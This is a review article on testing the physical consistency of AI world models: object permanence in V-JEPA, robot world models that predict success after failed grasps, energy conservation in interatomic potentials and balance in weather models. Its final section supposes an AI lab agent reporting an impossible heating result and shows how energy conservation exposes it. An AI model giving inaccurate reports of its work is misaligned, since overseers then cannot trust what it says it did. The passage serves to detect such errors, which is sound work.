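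The encoder is not the weak point in these scenes. In another test, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away. For 3.5 seconds afterwards, a linear probe on the encoder's representation of the box detected whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy. The encoder processes all the frames together, including those that show the ball, so this isn't memory in the usual sense. When the box opened after half a second, the encoder's probe found a ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes, and in none after longer delays.

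### A better score without better permanence

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. After this training, ViT-H's prediction counted as "present" in every scene where the box had closed over a ball, for delays of up to 2.9 seconds, and in no scene where the box had always been empty. The test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, which made the task easier, but the prediction still counted as "present" in 85% to 97% of the ball scenes when the background was natural video.

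The training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model improved because it had learned that hidden objects continue to exist, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions without the box task. Objects moved normally in the first, stayed still in the second, and jumped to random positions in each frame in the third, so the third had no continuous motion to learn.

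| ViT-H | Hidden moving ball "present" after 1.07 s | IntPhys, two earlier frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise over several settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.03 | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Normal motion | 0.88 | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 0.18 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Random positions | 0.58 | 88.7% | 91.0% |

All three new versions improved on IntPhys, although none learned to keep a ball in a closed box, where their "present" share was at most 0.30. With two earlier frames, the version trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well as the one trained on normal motion, even though it usually lost a moving ball. The ranking depends on the scoring rule, since the version trained on random positions slightly overtakes the one trained on motionless scenes when the score uses the lowest surprise over several settings. Part of the improvement probably came from training on simple rendered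 scenes, which look more like IntPhys than ordinary video does.

A higher IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at tracking hidden objects. The standard setting also limits what the benchmark can test, because its two frames cover about a quarter of a second. If an object is already hidden in the first frame, the model has no information about it.

Xie and Alanwar found the opposite in another version, which they trained on clips of real hands with a coin edited in. In eight new clips, it predicted a coin in the reopened hand when the hand had closed over one, but not when the coin had been taken away first or had never been there. The two training runs scored 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys, well below chance. Eight clips is a small sample, but if IntPhys measured permanence well, the scores should not have fallen so far.

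These results apply to one family of models. Xie and Alanwar's code also doesn't reproduce the published scores for the lowest-surprise rule, so the changes in ranking between rules may partly come from their implementation.

### The dispute between LeCun and Beyer

Yann LeCun, a coauthor of the V-JEPA papers, distinguishes world models from video generation. In his view, a world model should predict an abstract representation of what will happen, and a system can produce convincing video without being able to do this. Lucas Beyer, a computer vision researcher, and others cite the probe results against him. They argue that if plausibility is at least as easy to read from a video generator as from V-JEPA 2, generators must also have learned something about the physical world.

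Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "world model", which no experiment can settle. The rest is about whether a model learns less physics from generating video than from predicting representations. VideoMAEv2's poor scores support LeCun's view that it does. But Cosmos 4B, which predicts compressed video, scored 85.4% on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2%, so the choice between generating video and predicting representations can't fully explain the difference in scores.

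The probe results support Beyer on one point, that generators contain information about physical plausibility, but they don't show that generators use it to predict what happens next. The gap between containing information and using it can be large, as in V-JEPA 2, whose encoder represented the contents of the closed box while its predictor almost never did. Esmati and colleagues left V-JEPA 2's predictor out of their comparison, so they didn't test the part of the system that LeCun's argument is about.

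A fair test would start with two models of the same size, trained on the same footage, one to generate video and the other to predict representations. Both would receive the same scene and the same action, such as a robot pushing a ball twice as hard as in any training clip, and predict where the ball stops. Because models that predict representations, such as V-JEPA, don't generate images, testers would need equally well-tuned readouts for both models. They would then alter the activations that encode the ball's speed, probably dozens of dimensions at once, and check whether the predicted stopping point moves by the right distance.

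If the generator predicted as accurately as its rival and passed this check, LeCun would be wrong about what generators can learn. If a probe could read the ball's speed but changing the encoded speed didn't affect where the ball stopped, the results Beyer cites would still be correct, but they wouldn't show that the generator can predict the outcome of an action.

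## Comparing a robot's predicted outcome with the real one

Robot developers already rely on predictions about the outcomes of actions. They have to test a policy, the system that chooses a robot's actions, many times before they deploy it, and real tests are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Someone also has to put the objects back after every trial, and the positions vary slightly each time. Conventional simulators avoid these problems, but engineers have to build each scene by hand, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate.

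A world model needs only a picture of the starting scene. The policy chooses an action from the picture, the world model predicts what the robot will see next, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed the task. Developers can also test scenes that would be dangerous to set up. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team added hazards to starting pictures, looked for unsafe behaviour in the predicted videos, and reproduced some of it on real robots.

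### Failures that turn into successes

Suppose a robot's gripper closes beside a cup, but the world model shows the cup in the gripper. The policy continues as if the robot were holding the cup, and the test records a success. The developer may then deploy the robot even though it fails to grasp cups.

Comparing several policies won't necessarily reveal the problem. If a policy's real success rate is s, and the world model turns a fraction f of failures into successes, the predicted success rate is

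s + f(1 − s) = f + (1 − f)s.

With f = 0.5, a policy with a real success rate of 60% has a predicted rate of 80%, and one with a real rate of 90% has a predicted rate of 95%. The better policy still ranks first. Because the formula is linear, predicted and real success rates are perfectly correlated, even though the model predicts success for half of all real failures.

*DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty in a simulator. The line that best fitted the baseline model's predictions was 0.087 + 0.919s, where s is the true success rate. This is close to 0.087 + 0.913s, the formula for a model that turns 8.7% of failures into successes. The baseline did predict completed tasks after failed grasps. Individual predictions were much less regular than the line, with an average error of 12.9 percentage points, which further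 training on counterfactual examples reduced to 7.1.

Both world models that *WorldArena* (2026) used to test policies gave higher success rates than the simulator did, probably because robot training footage consists mostly of successful demonstrations. DeepMind's Veo-based model, however, ranked eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

Errors matter even more when developers use the world model to train the policy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe for improving them, because a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

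### Replaying real actions through seven models

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested world models against 335 recordings of real attempts to pick up fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. Human operators controlled two kinds of robot, the AgiBot G2 and YAM, or did the tasks with their own hands. A policy controlled the AgiBot in another 60 of the recordings. The human-operated recordings last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail.

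Each world model receives the first picture and the recorded actions, and predicts the whole video. A still picture alone allows many futures, but the actions rule out most of them, so a comparison with the recording is much fairer here than it is for an ordinary video generator. Duan and colleagues use four measures, each from 0 to 100:

- Physical state: at the end of each attempt, a VLM checks the predicted picture against statements that are true of the real one, such as that the gripper is holding the green cup.
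- Spatial alignment: software matches visual features of the arm and the handled objects, and measures how far they are from their real positions.
- Local fidelity: software compares the appearance of the arm and objects with the recording and ignores the background.
- Agreement across cameras: for models that predict several camera views, software checks whether the arm is in the right place in all of them.

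The main score is the average of physical state, spatial alignment and local fidelity. These are the results for the human-operated AgiBot, with the score for the first 30 seconds followed by the score for the full recording:

| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 → 60.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 73.9 → 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 → 33.4 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 54.0 → 26.6 |
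| DreamDojo | 53.3 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 50.6 → 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 → 38.3 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 49.6 → 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 → 42.1 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 49.2 → 35.0 |

(Duan and colleagues tested two more models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, only on human hands. They tested Cosmos 3 on human hands as well as on both robots.)

In one fruit-picking attempt, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the predicted video showed a successful grasp. In another example, the predicted arm moved roughly as it should, with an alignment score of 80.8, but the drawer stayed open in the prediction even though the real robot had closed it.

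Separate scores for the arm and the object show that this problem is general. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3's alignment score was 89.4 for the arm but only 45.4 for the handled object, and IRASim's scores were 78.8 and 29.1. Every model had a gap like this, on both robots and with human hands. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's motion also depends on contact, weight and friction, which the model has to infer.

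All five models did worse over the full recording because each stretch of predicted video becomes the starting point for the next. Cosmos 3 came second over 30 seconds but last over the full recording. GE-Sim 2.0 held up best, perhaps because it receives each action as a map of where the arm should appear in the picture. Its developers had also trained it on an earlier AgiBot robot, and its lead over the next-best model shrank from 19.9 points on the AgiBot to 6.8 on the YAM.

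When the policy controlled the AgiBot, IRASim scored 62.2 for physical state and GE-Sim scored 57.0, a difference within the margin of error. GE-Sim was far better at spatial alignment, scoring 78.7 to IRASim's 51.6, so placing the arm more accurately didn't lead to more accurate predictions of the outcome.

Duan and colleagues compared their measures with the choices 119 people made between pairs of predictions, and the two agreed 88% to 93% of the time. The VLM judge may still be too lenient. In 40 cases, the team replaced the final picture of an attempt with one from before the required outcome happened. The physical state score should have dropped to zero, but on average it fell by only 67.9%. The score also combines successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often a model predicts success when the real attempt failed.

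### Actions that should fail

*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this bias directly. It takes actions that complete a task and changes them so that the task should fail, for example by halving the commands to the hand so that the grip is weak, opening the hand while it is carrying an object, or making the arm overshoot its target. A model's failure-preservation score is the percentage of these cases in which it doesn't predict success.

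Nobody recorded what the altered actions would really do, so MiraBench also needs a way to judge physics without a reference video. It defines physical adherence as

1 − (1/K) Σ δₖ,

where K is the number of constraints and δₖ, between 0 and 1, is how badly the video violates constraint k. To check that an object stays the same, a VLM compares ten pairs of frames, each half a video apart. The video loses ten points for every pair in which the object's shape, material, size or colour changes implausibly. Other checks cover objects that reappear after something hides them, and the way objects fall and bounce. A frozen video would get full marks for keeping its objects the same, so this score is only informative alongside a test of whether the model follows the actions.

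Yang and colleagues tested 12 versions of models, some controlled by motor commands and some by text. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Object stays the same | Normal task completed | Failure preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 2B, trained further on one robot | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B (text) | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
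| Happy Horse (text) | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (text) | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Kling's predictions showed every normal task being completed but reproduced only about a third of the failures. Further training on footage from one robot made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal tasks but worse at predicting failure, as one would expect if most of the footage showed successes.

Almost all of the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, so each probably comes from about 39 videos and is less precise than it looks. The scores also seem to measure more than optimism. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of normal tasks, yet MiraBench counts it as predicting success for 87% of the altered actions. The judge compares the video for the altered actions with the video for the normal ones, so a model that ignores the change can probably count as optimistic even if neither video shows a success.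 The scores may also understate optimism, since Yang and colleagues warn that Wan's poor image quality can make a predicted success hard to recognise.

The text prompts cause another problem. One prompt describes a robot that grasps an apple with its wrist bent awkwardly and then moves to place the apple in a crate. A video in which the apple reaches the crate is a reasonable response to that prompt but would count as optimism bias.

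It is also unclear how many of the altered actions would really fail, though Yang and colleagues assume that all of them would. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered actions in the same ways, at several strengths, and ran them in a simulator. In one set of tasks, 484 of the altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. The robots and strengths differed from MiraBench's, but some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as errors may be correct.

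### Learning from failures that really happened

Xu and colleagues measured optimism as the share of confirmed failures that a model predicted would succeed. They tested a released model that scores how well each action sequence should turn out, and counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The model predicted success for 79% of the confirmed failures. After they trained it further on altered sequences, including both failures and successes, its optimism fell to 30%, and to 38% on average over four training runs.

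The improvement came with more false predictions of failure. The new model made them for 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% for a model that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. On a set of longer tasks, even the released model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99% of successes. A test that included only failures would give that model an excellent score, even though it predicts failure for almost every sequence.

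The model learned more from altered versions of successful actions than from failures that a policy had produced by itself. With the same number of failures and amount of training, the average gap between the values for successful and failing actions was 0.124 after training on altered actions and 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. The altered sequences keep the starting scene and the early actions the same, so the model can learn which change in action caused the failure.

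The method also worked on a physical robot arm. Xu and colleagues recorded the arm carrying out successful and failing actions, then checked which recording the predicted video resembled more. When a video model was trained further on successes alone, 27 of its 30 predictions for failing actions looked more like the success. The count was 10 of 30 after training on the altered actions.

### Using earlier contact to check a prediction

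A robot that is about to act has no recording of the outcome, so developers often check whether a model's predictions agree with one another. Badly wrong predictions can pass such checks. Mehta and Baviskar point out in *IMPLY* (2026) that an earlier method, which checks whether the predicted actions match the predicted frames, passes a video in which nothing moves. They designed IMPLY mainly to catch a less obvious error, in which a model predicts the motion of a typical object regardless of which object is in front of the robot.

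Friction brings a sliding box to rest after a distance v²/(2μg), where v is its initial speed and μ is the coefficient of friction. A model that always uses μ = 0.4 predicts slides of 0.51 metres at 2 m/s and 2.04 metres at 4 m/s. These predictions are consistent with each other, but if someone has already seen this box slide 1.02 metres at 2 m/s, then μ is 0.2 and both predictions are wrong.

IMPLY uses earlier pushes in the same way. A puck strikes an object of unknown mass m and friction μ at a known speed, and the object slides. A simulator provides a table f(v, m, μ) of the logarithm of the sliding distance. The robot has already seen two pushes at speeds uⱼ with distances dⱼ, and the world model predicts distances d̂ₖ for new speeds vₖ. The software looks for the mass and friction that minimise

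Σⱼ (f(uⱼ, m, μ) − log dⱼ)² + Σₖ (f(vₖ, m, μ) − log d̂ₖ)².

The typical size of the remaining errors is the disagreement score. If it is high, no single object can explain both the real pushes and the predictions. Mehta and Baviskar tested the score on four artificial models, with and without the real pushes:

| Artificial model | Predictions only | With two real pushes |
|---|---|---|
| True physics | 0.005 | 0.006 |
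| Mass and friction change between predictions | 0.310 | 0.276 |
| Always the typical slide | 0.006 | 0.165 |
| Nothing moves | 4.715 | 4.114 |

The frozen model fails even without the real pushes, because every object in the table slides at least a little. The model that always predicts the typical slide is almost indistinguishable from the true physics until the real pushes are included.

They then trained V-JEPA 2-AC on this task and tested it on 300 new objects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the differences between objects when it was given two earlier pushes of the right object, but only 0.05 when it was given pushes of a different object. The score based on predictions alone was better for the right pushes on 52% of objects, about the same as guessing, while IMPLY's score was better for the right pushes on 73%. IMPLY also helped choose between predictions. Picking the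 set with the lowest IMPLY score for each object gave an average error of 0.306, compared with 0.303 for the best possible choice and 0.392 for the consensus of the sets.

IMPLY needs a good simulator, an earlier push of the same object, and one known type of contact. It currently can't check whether a gripper will hold a cup or how a towel will fold. Once two pushes have revealed an object's mass and friction, the simulator could predict the next slide by itself, which makes the check less useful. It would be more valuable where the simulator covers only part of a task, such as a push before a grasp.

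Mehta and Baviskar haven't yet shown that IMPLY works on generated video. They tried to adapt Cosmos-Predict2, but the box in its videos moved 26 millimetres at every speed, although the true distances ranged from 26 to 159 millimetres. They didn't score the model for that reason.

### Do better scores mean a more useful model?

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared physical errors in generated video with the success of robot policies. The team's software detects objects that appear, vanish, drift or jump when the real ones don't, and combines these errors into a severity score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. On footage of a humanoid robot, Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.406 and its successor, Predict2.5, scored 0.501. The team then adapted both models to robot control and tested the resulting policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The Predict2 policy succeeded 95.45%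 of the time, and the Predict2.5 policy 86.70%.

The order matches, but a score with no predictive value would order two models correctly half the time. On footage of a different robot, Predict2 had the slightly worse score, 0.699 against 0.682, and would have been the wrong choice. Khose and colleagues describe the result as a test of a single pair. The result also concerns models that help produce policies rather than test them.

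Ma and colleagues had far more test data. They joined 324,000 generated video segments into complete robot attempts and had people rate each attempt from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the real one. Some automatic scores predicted these ratings well, including those for whether objects kept their appearance (a correlation of 0.88) and whether the perspective was plausible (0.86). A vision-language model's rating of contact, force and friction had a correlation of −0.11. The score for steady backgrounds had a correlation of −0.45, partly because a motionless video scores well on steadiness.

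Human raters give an attempt with the right outcome a 3 if the video is good and a 2 if it is flawed, so the scale itself creates part of the correlation between ratings and appearance. The result for contact and force is evidence against relying on a VLM to judge physics, but measured physical errors might predict usefulness better than a VLM's judgments do. None of these studies tests this with conservation errors like those CrashTwin measures.

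Video appearance predicted a robot's success less well in *WorldArena*, which combined 16 measures of video into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, but only 0.360 with success when the world model planned the robot's actions.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing predicted and real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. With so few policies, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.85. The world model also received the actions recorded in the real sessions, which can reveal the outcome because a robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 when policies reacted to the world model's own predictions.

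*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower correlations in a stricter test. It compared five policies within each of 20 simulated tasks, so a world model could not score well just by predicting that some tasks are harder than others. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.597 with the true success rates, and the other six models ranged from −0.307 to 0.260. A second run of the simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with the first, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

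Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy fail. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes with very different success rates and gave each pair to all seven models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the model predicted too small a difference. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

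## Conservation tests of AI simulators in chemistry and weather

AI simulators in chemistry and weather forecasting output numbers instead of pictures, which makes it easier to test whether a model that breaks a conservation law is less useful. A tester can calculate the energy of a molecule or the mass of the air from those numbers, without a VLM or the tracking errors that made the results for generated car crashes hard to interpret.

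### How a wrong force creates energy

To simulate a molecule, chemists calculate the force on each atom, move the atoms a tiny step according to Newton's laws, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so developers train neural networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, to predict their results.

Some of these networks predict only the potential energy E of the atoms. The computer then calculates the forces, F = −∇E, from how E changes as the atoms move. Direct-force models predict the forces separately, which is two to three times faster according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026).

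Computing the forces from the potential energy E, as F = −∇E, guarantees that energy is conserved. When an atom moves with velocity v, its kinetic energy changes at the rate F·v and the potential energy changes at the rate ∇E·v, so the two rates add up to zero. An atom that travels from A to B therefore gains E(A) − E(B) in kinetic energy whichever route it takes, and its kinetic energy is unchanged after a round trip.

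A direct-force model has no such guarantee. Suppose it predicts an upward force of 10x and no sideways force on an atom at position (x, y). Distances are in ångströms, roughly the size of an atom, and energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). The atom moves around a square with sides of one ångström, starting at the origin and going right, up, left and down. The force does 10 meV of work on the way up, where x is 1, and none on the way down, where x is 0, or along the horizontal sides. The atom therefore gains 10 meV every time it returns to its starting point. A potential energy of −10xy would give the same upward force, but also a sideways force of 10y, which would remove the 10 meV along the top of the square.

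Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested whether models conserve energy by rotating and deforming one water molecule in liquid water, then returning it to its starting position. The conservative models, which derive their forces from an energy, did zero total work to within rounding error. Four direct-force models did 15, 132, −241 and −410 meV of work. For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV.

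A single loop can prove that a model doesn't conserve energy, but it can't rank models, because another loop would give different totals. ORB, a general-purpose model, had the smallest error on this loop, but simulations run with it heated up much faster than those run with the model that had an error of 132 meV.

### Heating water by accident

The other model, PET-NC, is a direct-force model that Bigi and colleagues trained specifically on water. In a simulation of isolated water, the temperature should stay close to its starting value. With PET-NC it rose by about seven trillion degrees per second, and with ORB about ten times as fast. At PET-NC's rate, the water warms by only 0.007 degrees in one femtosecond, a typical time step, and no test of single steps would reveal that. After 100 picoseconds (100,000 such steps), the rise would be 700 degrees. PET-NC's average force error was only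 about 30% higher than the conservative version's, so it was a poor indicator of this heating.

Chemists often add a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. These are the errors in average temperature, in degrees, for water that should be at 300 kelvin:

| Model | Thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB | Each atom, weak | +51.0 | +60.4 | +33 |
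| ORB | Each atom, strong | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| ORB | Whole system | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |
| PET-NC | Whole system | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| PET, conservative | Whole system | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

A thermostat that acts on the whole system hides ORB's temperature errors, because the average is only one degree too high while the hydrogen is far too hot and the oxygen far too cold. A strong thermostat on each atom fixes the temperatures but slows the diffusion of the water by a factor of about five. This makes the simulation useless for measuring diffusion and cancels the speed advantage of predicting forces directly.

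### Does passing the energy test predict accuracy?

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that conserve energy also predict the properties of materials better. They first changed one design choice at a time in their own model, eSEN, and ran 88 simulations of 100 picoseconds for each version. A version that predicted forces directly, instead of deriving them from the energy, failed to conserve energy, although its force error on the standard test set was slightly lower than the original's (43.6 against 44.0 meV per ångström). A version that capped the number of neighbours per atom also failed to conserve energy, with a force error of 44.1. It derives forces from the energy, but that energy jumps whenever one neighbour replaces another.

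They also compared released models on three tasks. The models below all learned from the same collection of materials or part of it:

| Model | Forces | Finding stable materials (higher is better) | Error in thermal conductivity | Error in vibrational entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | From energy | 0.831 | 0.340 | 13 |
| eqV2 | Direct | 0.815 | 1.676 | 224 |
| ORB v2 | Direct | 0.765 | 1.725 | 476 |
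| SevenNet-l3i5 | From energy | 0.760 | 0.550 | 28 |
| MACE-MP-0 | From energy | 0.669 | 0.647 | 60 |
| CHGNet | From energy, but failed the energy test | 0.613 | 1.717 | 114 |

eqV2 was second-best at finding stable materials but had one of the largest errors in thermal conductivity. Among the models that passed the energy test, a lower error on the standard test set went with better predictions of conductivity and entropy. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that developers can rely on the standard error once a model has passed.

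Failing the energy test is partly a sign of a different fault, though, which is that a model's forces are uneven over short distances. Vibrations depend on how the force changes over a tiny displacement d, which chemists calculate as (F(x + d) − F(x))/d. Any error in the difference between the two forces is divided by d, so it counts 20 times as much at 0.01 ångströms as at 0.2. When Fu and colleagues used the larger displacement, ORB's entropy error fell from 476 to 34 and eqV2's from 224 to 26, both lower than MACE's 60. The models still didn't conserve energy, so most of their original error must have come from the uneven forces.

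Poor training can also cause a failure. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that energy drifted more than 100 times as fast in an undertrained copy of a model as in the fully trained one.

### Fourteen checks on 64 models

In the largest recent comparison, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) ran 14 checks on 64 models. None of the checks needs a quantum-mechanical calculation for comparison. For example, rotating a molecule shouldn't change its energy, and if moving atom A changes the force on atom B, moving B must change the force on A by the same amount. All the models have small reported errors on standard tests, but their overall scores on these checks ranged from 0.95 down to 0.01.

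ORB-v3 has a direct version, which predicts forces without going through the energy, and a conservative version, which calculates them from the slope of the predicted energy. Both use the same underlying network, so comparing them shows the effect of how the forces are produced. On the check that compares force with the slope of the energy, the direct version scored 0.21 and the conservative version 0.82. Running a simulation forwards and then backwards doesn't test energy conservation, because any force that depends only on position can pass.

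The overall score does not rank models by usefulness. MACE-MPA-0 came first with 0.95, and a version of eSEN trained on more data scored 0.70. But in Fu and colleagues' tests, this version of eSEN had a much lower error in thermal conductivity, 0.170 against 0.412. Both models conserve energy almost perfectly. eSEN lost most of its points on other checks, such as whether mirror symmetry holds for the stress in a crystal, which seem to matter less for conductivity.

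### A weather model with realistic reactions

AI weather models predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one. Most learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Many physical tests of AI weather models use geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, the force pushing air towards low pressure nearly cancels the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation, so large-scale winds blow almost along lines of equal pressure. This balance is only approximate, unlike energy conservation. Small departures from it accompany rising air and rain, so a good forecast should depart from balance about as much as the real atmosphere does.

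In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Huawei's Pangu-Weather four situations unlike its training data. In one, they lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres in one region without adding any wind to match. After an hour, air was flowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. By six hours, the wind had turned to blow almost around the dip, as the Coriolis effect requires, and the dip had shrunk to 58 metres.

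In another experiment, weak low-pressure systems over the Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if the initial drop in pressure exceeded about 5 hectopascals (hPa). A storm that grew rapidly with water vapour present died out when Hakim and Masanam removed it. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than typical weather sequences. But they didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they could judge the type of response more reliably than its size.

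### Good scores and weak storms

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather underestimated the strength of several weather features. The model's grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, but its forecasts lost detail at scales below about 500 to 700 kilometres. Winds that depart from geostrophic balance were too weak, and air rose and sank about 40% more slowly than in a physics-based forecast with the same grid. These averages cover only a few days in September 2023. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa for typhoon Doksuri. IFS, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, predicted 957 hPa, and the actual pressure was 944 hPa.

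On standard scores, Pangu-Weather still matched IFS for the first three days and was slightly better from then until day ten, partly because squared error favors blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 hPa at one of two equally likely places. A forecast that picks one place has a mean squared error of 0 if it is right and 1,600 if it is wrong, or 800 on average. A forecast of a half-strength storm at both places always has an error of 400, so it scores better even though it shows something that can't happen.

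Hakim and Masanam's results don't contradict Bonavita's. A model can react to a disturbance in the right way and still make storms too weak.

### Newer weather tests

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured conservation directly, using ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020. The total mass of dry air should stay constant, while water and energy should follow the trend in ERA5. These are the results over the full ten days:

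| Model | Dry air, % per day | Water, % per day | Energy, % per day | Finest detail kept, km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics) | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 | 505 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 | 1,127 |
| NeuralGCM (physics and AI) | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 | 315 |

Energy drift doesn't distinguish the physics-based model from the AI models here, since IFS drifted more than four times as fast as GraphCast. NeuralGCM's result for dry air is also less impressive than it looks, because almost all of the calculated mass comes from surface pressure, which Kasteleyn and colleagues took from ERA5 for NeuralGCM. The loss of fine detail is much clearer evidence against GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

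The problems are mostly at small scales. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) converted the internal activations of three AI models into weather maps. Large-scale winds were in balance at every stage of processing, but smaller-scale winds came into balance only in later layers.

*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different fault in Bris, a Norwegian model with a finer grid, whose points are 2.5 kilometres apart. During the storm Poly in July 2023, Bris had a lower average error in wind speed than the physics-based model MEPS. But away from the storm's centre, its winds were much further from geostrophic balance than those of MEPS, because its pressure patterns contained fine-scale noise. Dividing small pressure errors by the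 short distance between grid points produces large errors in the pressure gradient, just as dividing by a short distance magnifies errors in the vibration calculations. Averaging over blocks of 13 by 13 grid points removed most of the imbalance.

Bris also underestimated the strongest winds. Six hours ahead, it predicted a maximum of 23.5 metres per second, compared with 26.1 from MEPS and 26.4 in the analysis, the best estimate of what happened. The imbalance can't explain this, since Bris was closer than MEPS to the expected balance near the storm's centre. A tester who assumed that less imbalance is always better would have preferred Bris where its winds were worst. This evidence comes from only one storm, but it was the kind of rare, damaging storm that forecasters most need to get right.

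### When a violation matters

Conservation errors that are harmless in a short run can build up and ruin a long one. GraphCast's loss of dry air lowers the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa over ten days, which hardly matters to a weather forecast. If the loss continued at the same rate for a year, the drop would be about 11 hPa, far too much for a climate simulation. Bonavita considers models like Pangu-Weather useful for large-scale forecasts several days ahead, where users don't need every detail to be physically consistent, but less useful for vertical motion and rain.

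In chemistry, direct forces are often good enough for relaxation, which means moving atoms to a nearby stable arrangement. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a direct-force model that did this better than a leading conservative one. Results depend on the model's accuracy and the material. With strict stopping rules, the direct-force model PET-NC relaxed 52% of Bigi and colleagues' liquid water samples, compared with 58% for its conservative version. ORB, a direct-force model with no special training on water, relaxed only 9%, while the conservative general-purpose models MACE and SevenNet relaxed 83% and 88%.

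New conditions are riskier for a model that has only learned to conserve energy approximately. In a simulation of graphene, ORB's temperature rose explosively, possibly because its training data didn't include graphene, while MACE and SevenNet stayed steady. A model that derives forces from a predicted energy conserves that energy for any material, but the prediction can still be wrong. One of Bigi and colleagues' conservative models had about twice the force error of another but conserved energy just as well.

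Developers can combine speed with conservation. Bigi and colleagues trained one model to predict both direct and conservative forces, then ran simulations with the faster direct forces, correcting them with conservative forces every eighth step. The temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen were right to within about a degree, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. NeuralGCM similarly combines a neural network with a solver for the equations of air flow. Its forecasts keep their fine detail for the full ten days, but it takes about six times as much compute to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

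## Checking an agent's reasoning and reports

Energy conservation can expose an error in a written report as well as in a simulation. Suppose an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment reports that a 2 kW heater warmed 1 kg of water by 80 degrees in 60 seconds. Warming 1 kg of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kJ, so warming it by 80 degrees takes about 335 kJ. The heater can supply only 120 kJ in 60 seconds, enough for about 29 degrees. Either at least one number is wrong, or the report leaves out another source of heat.

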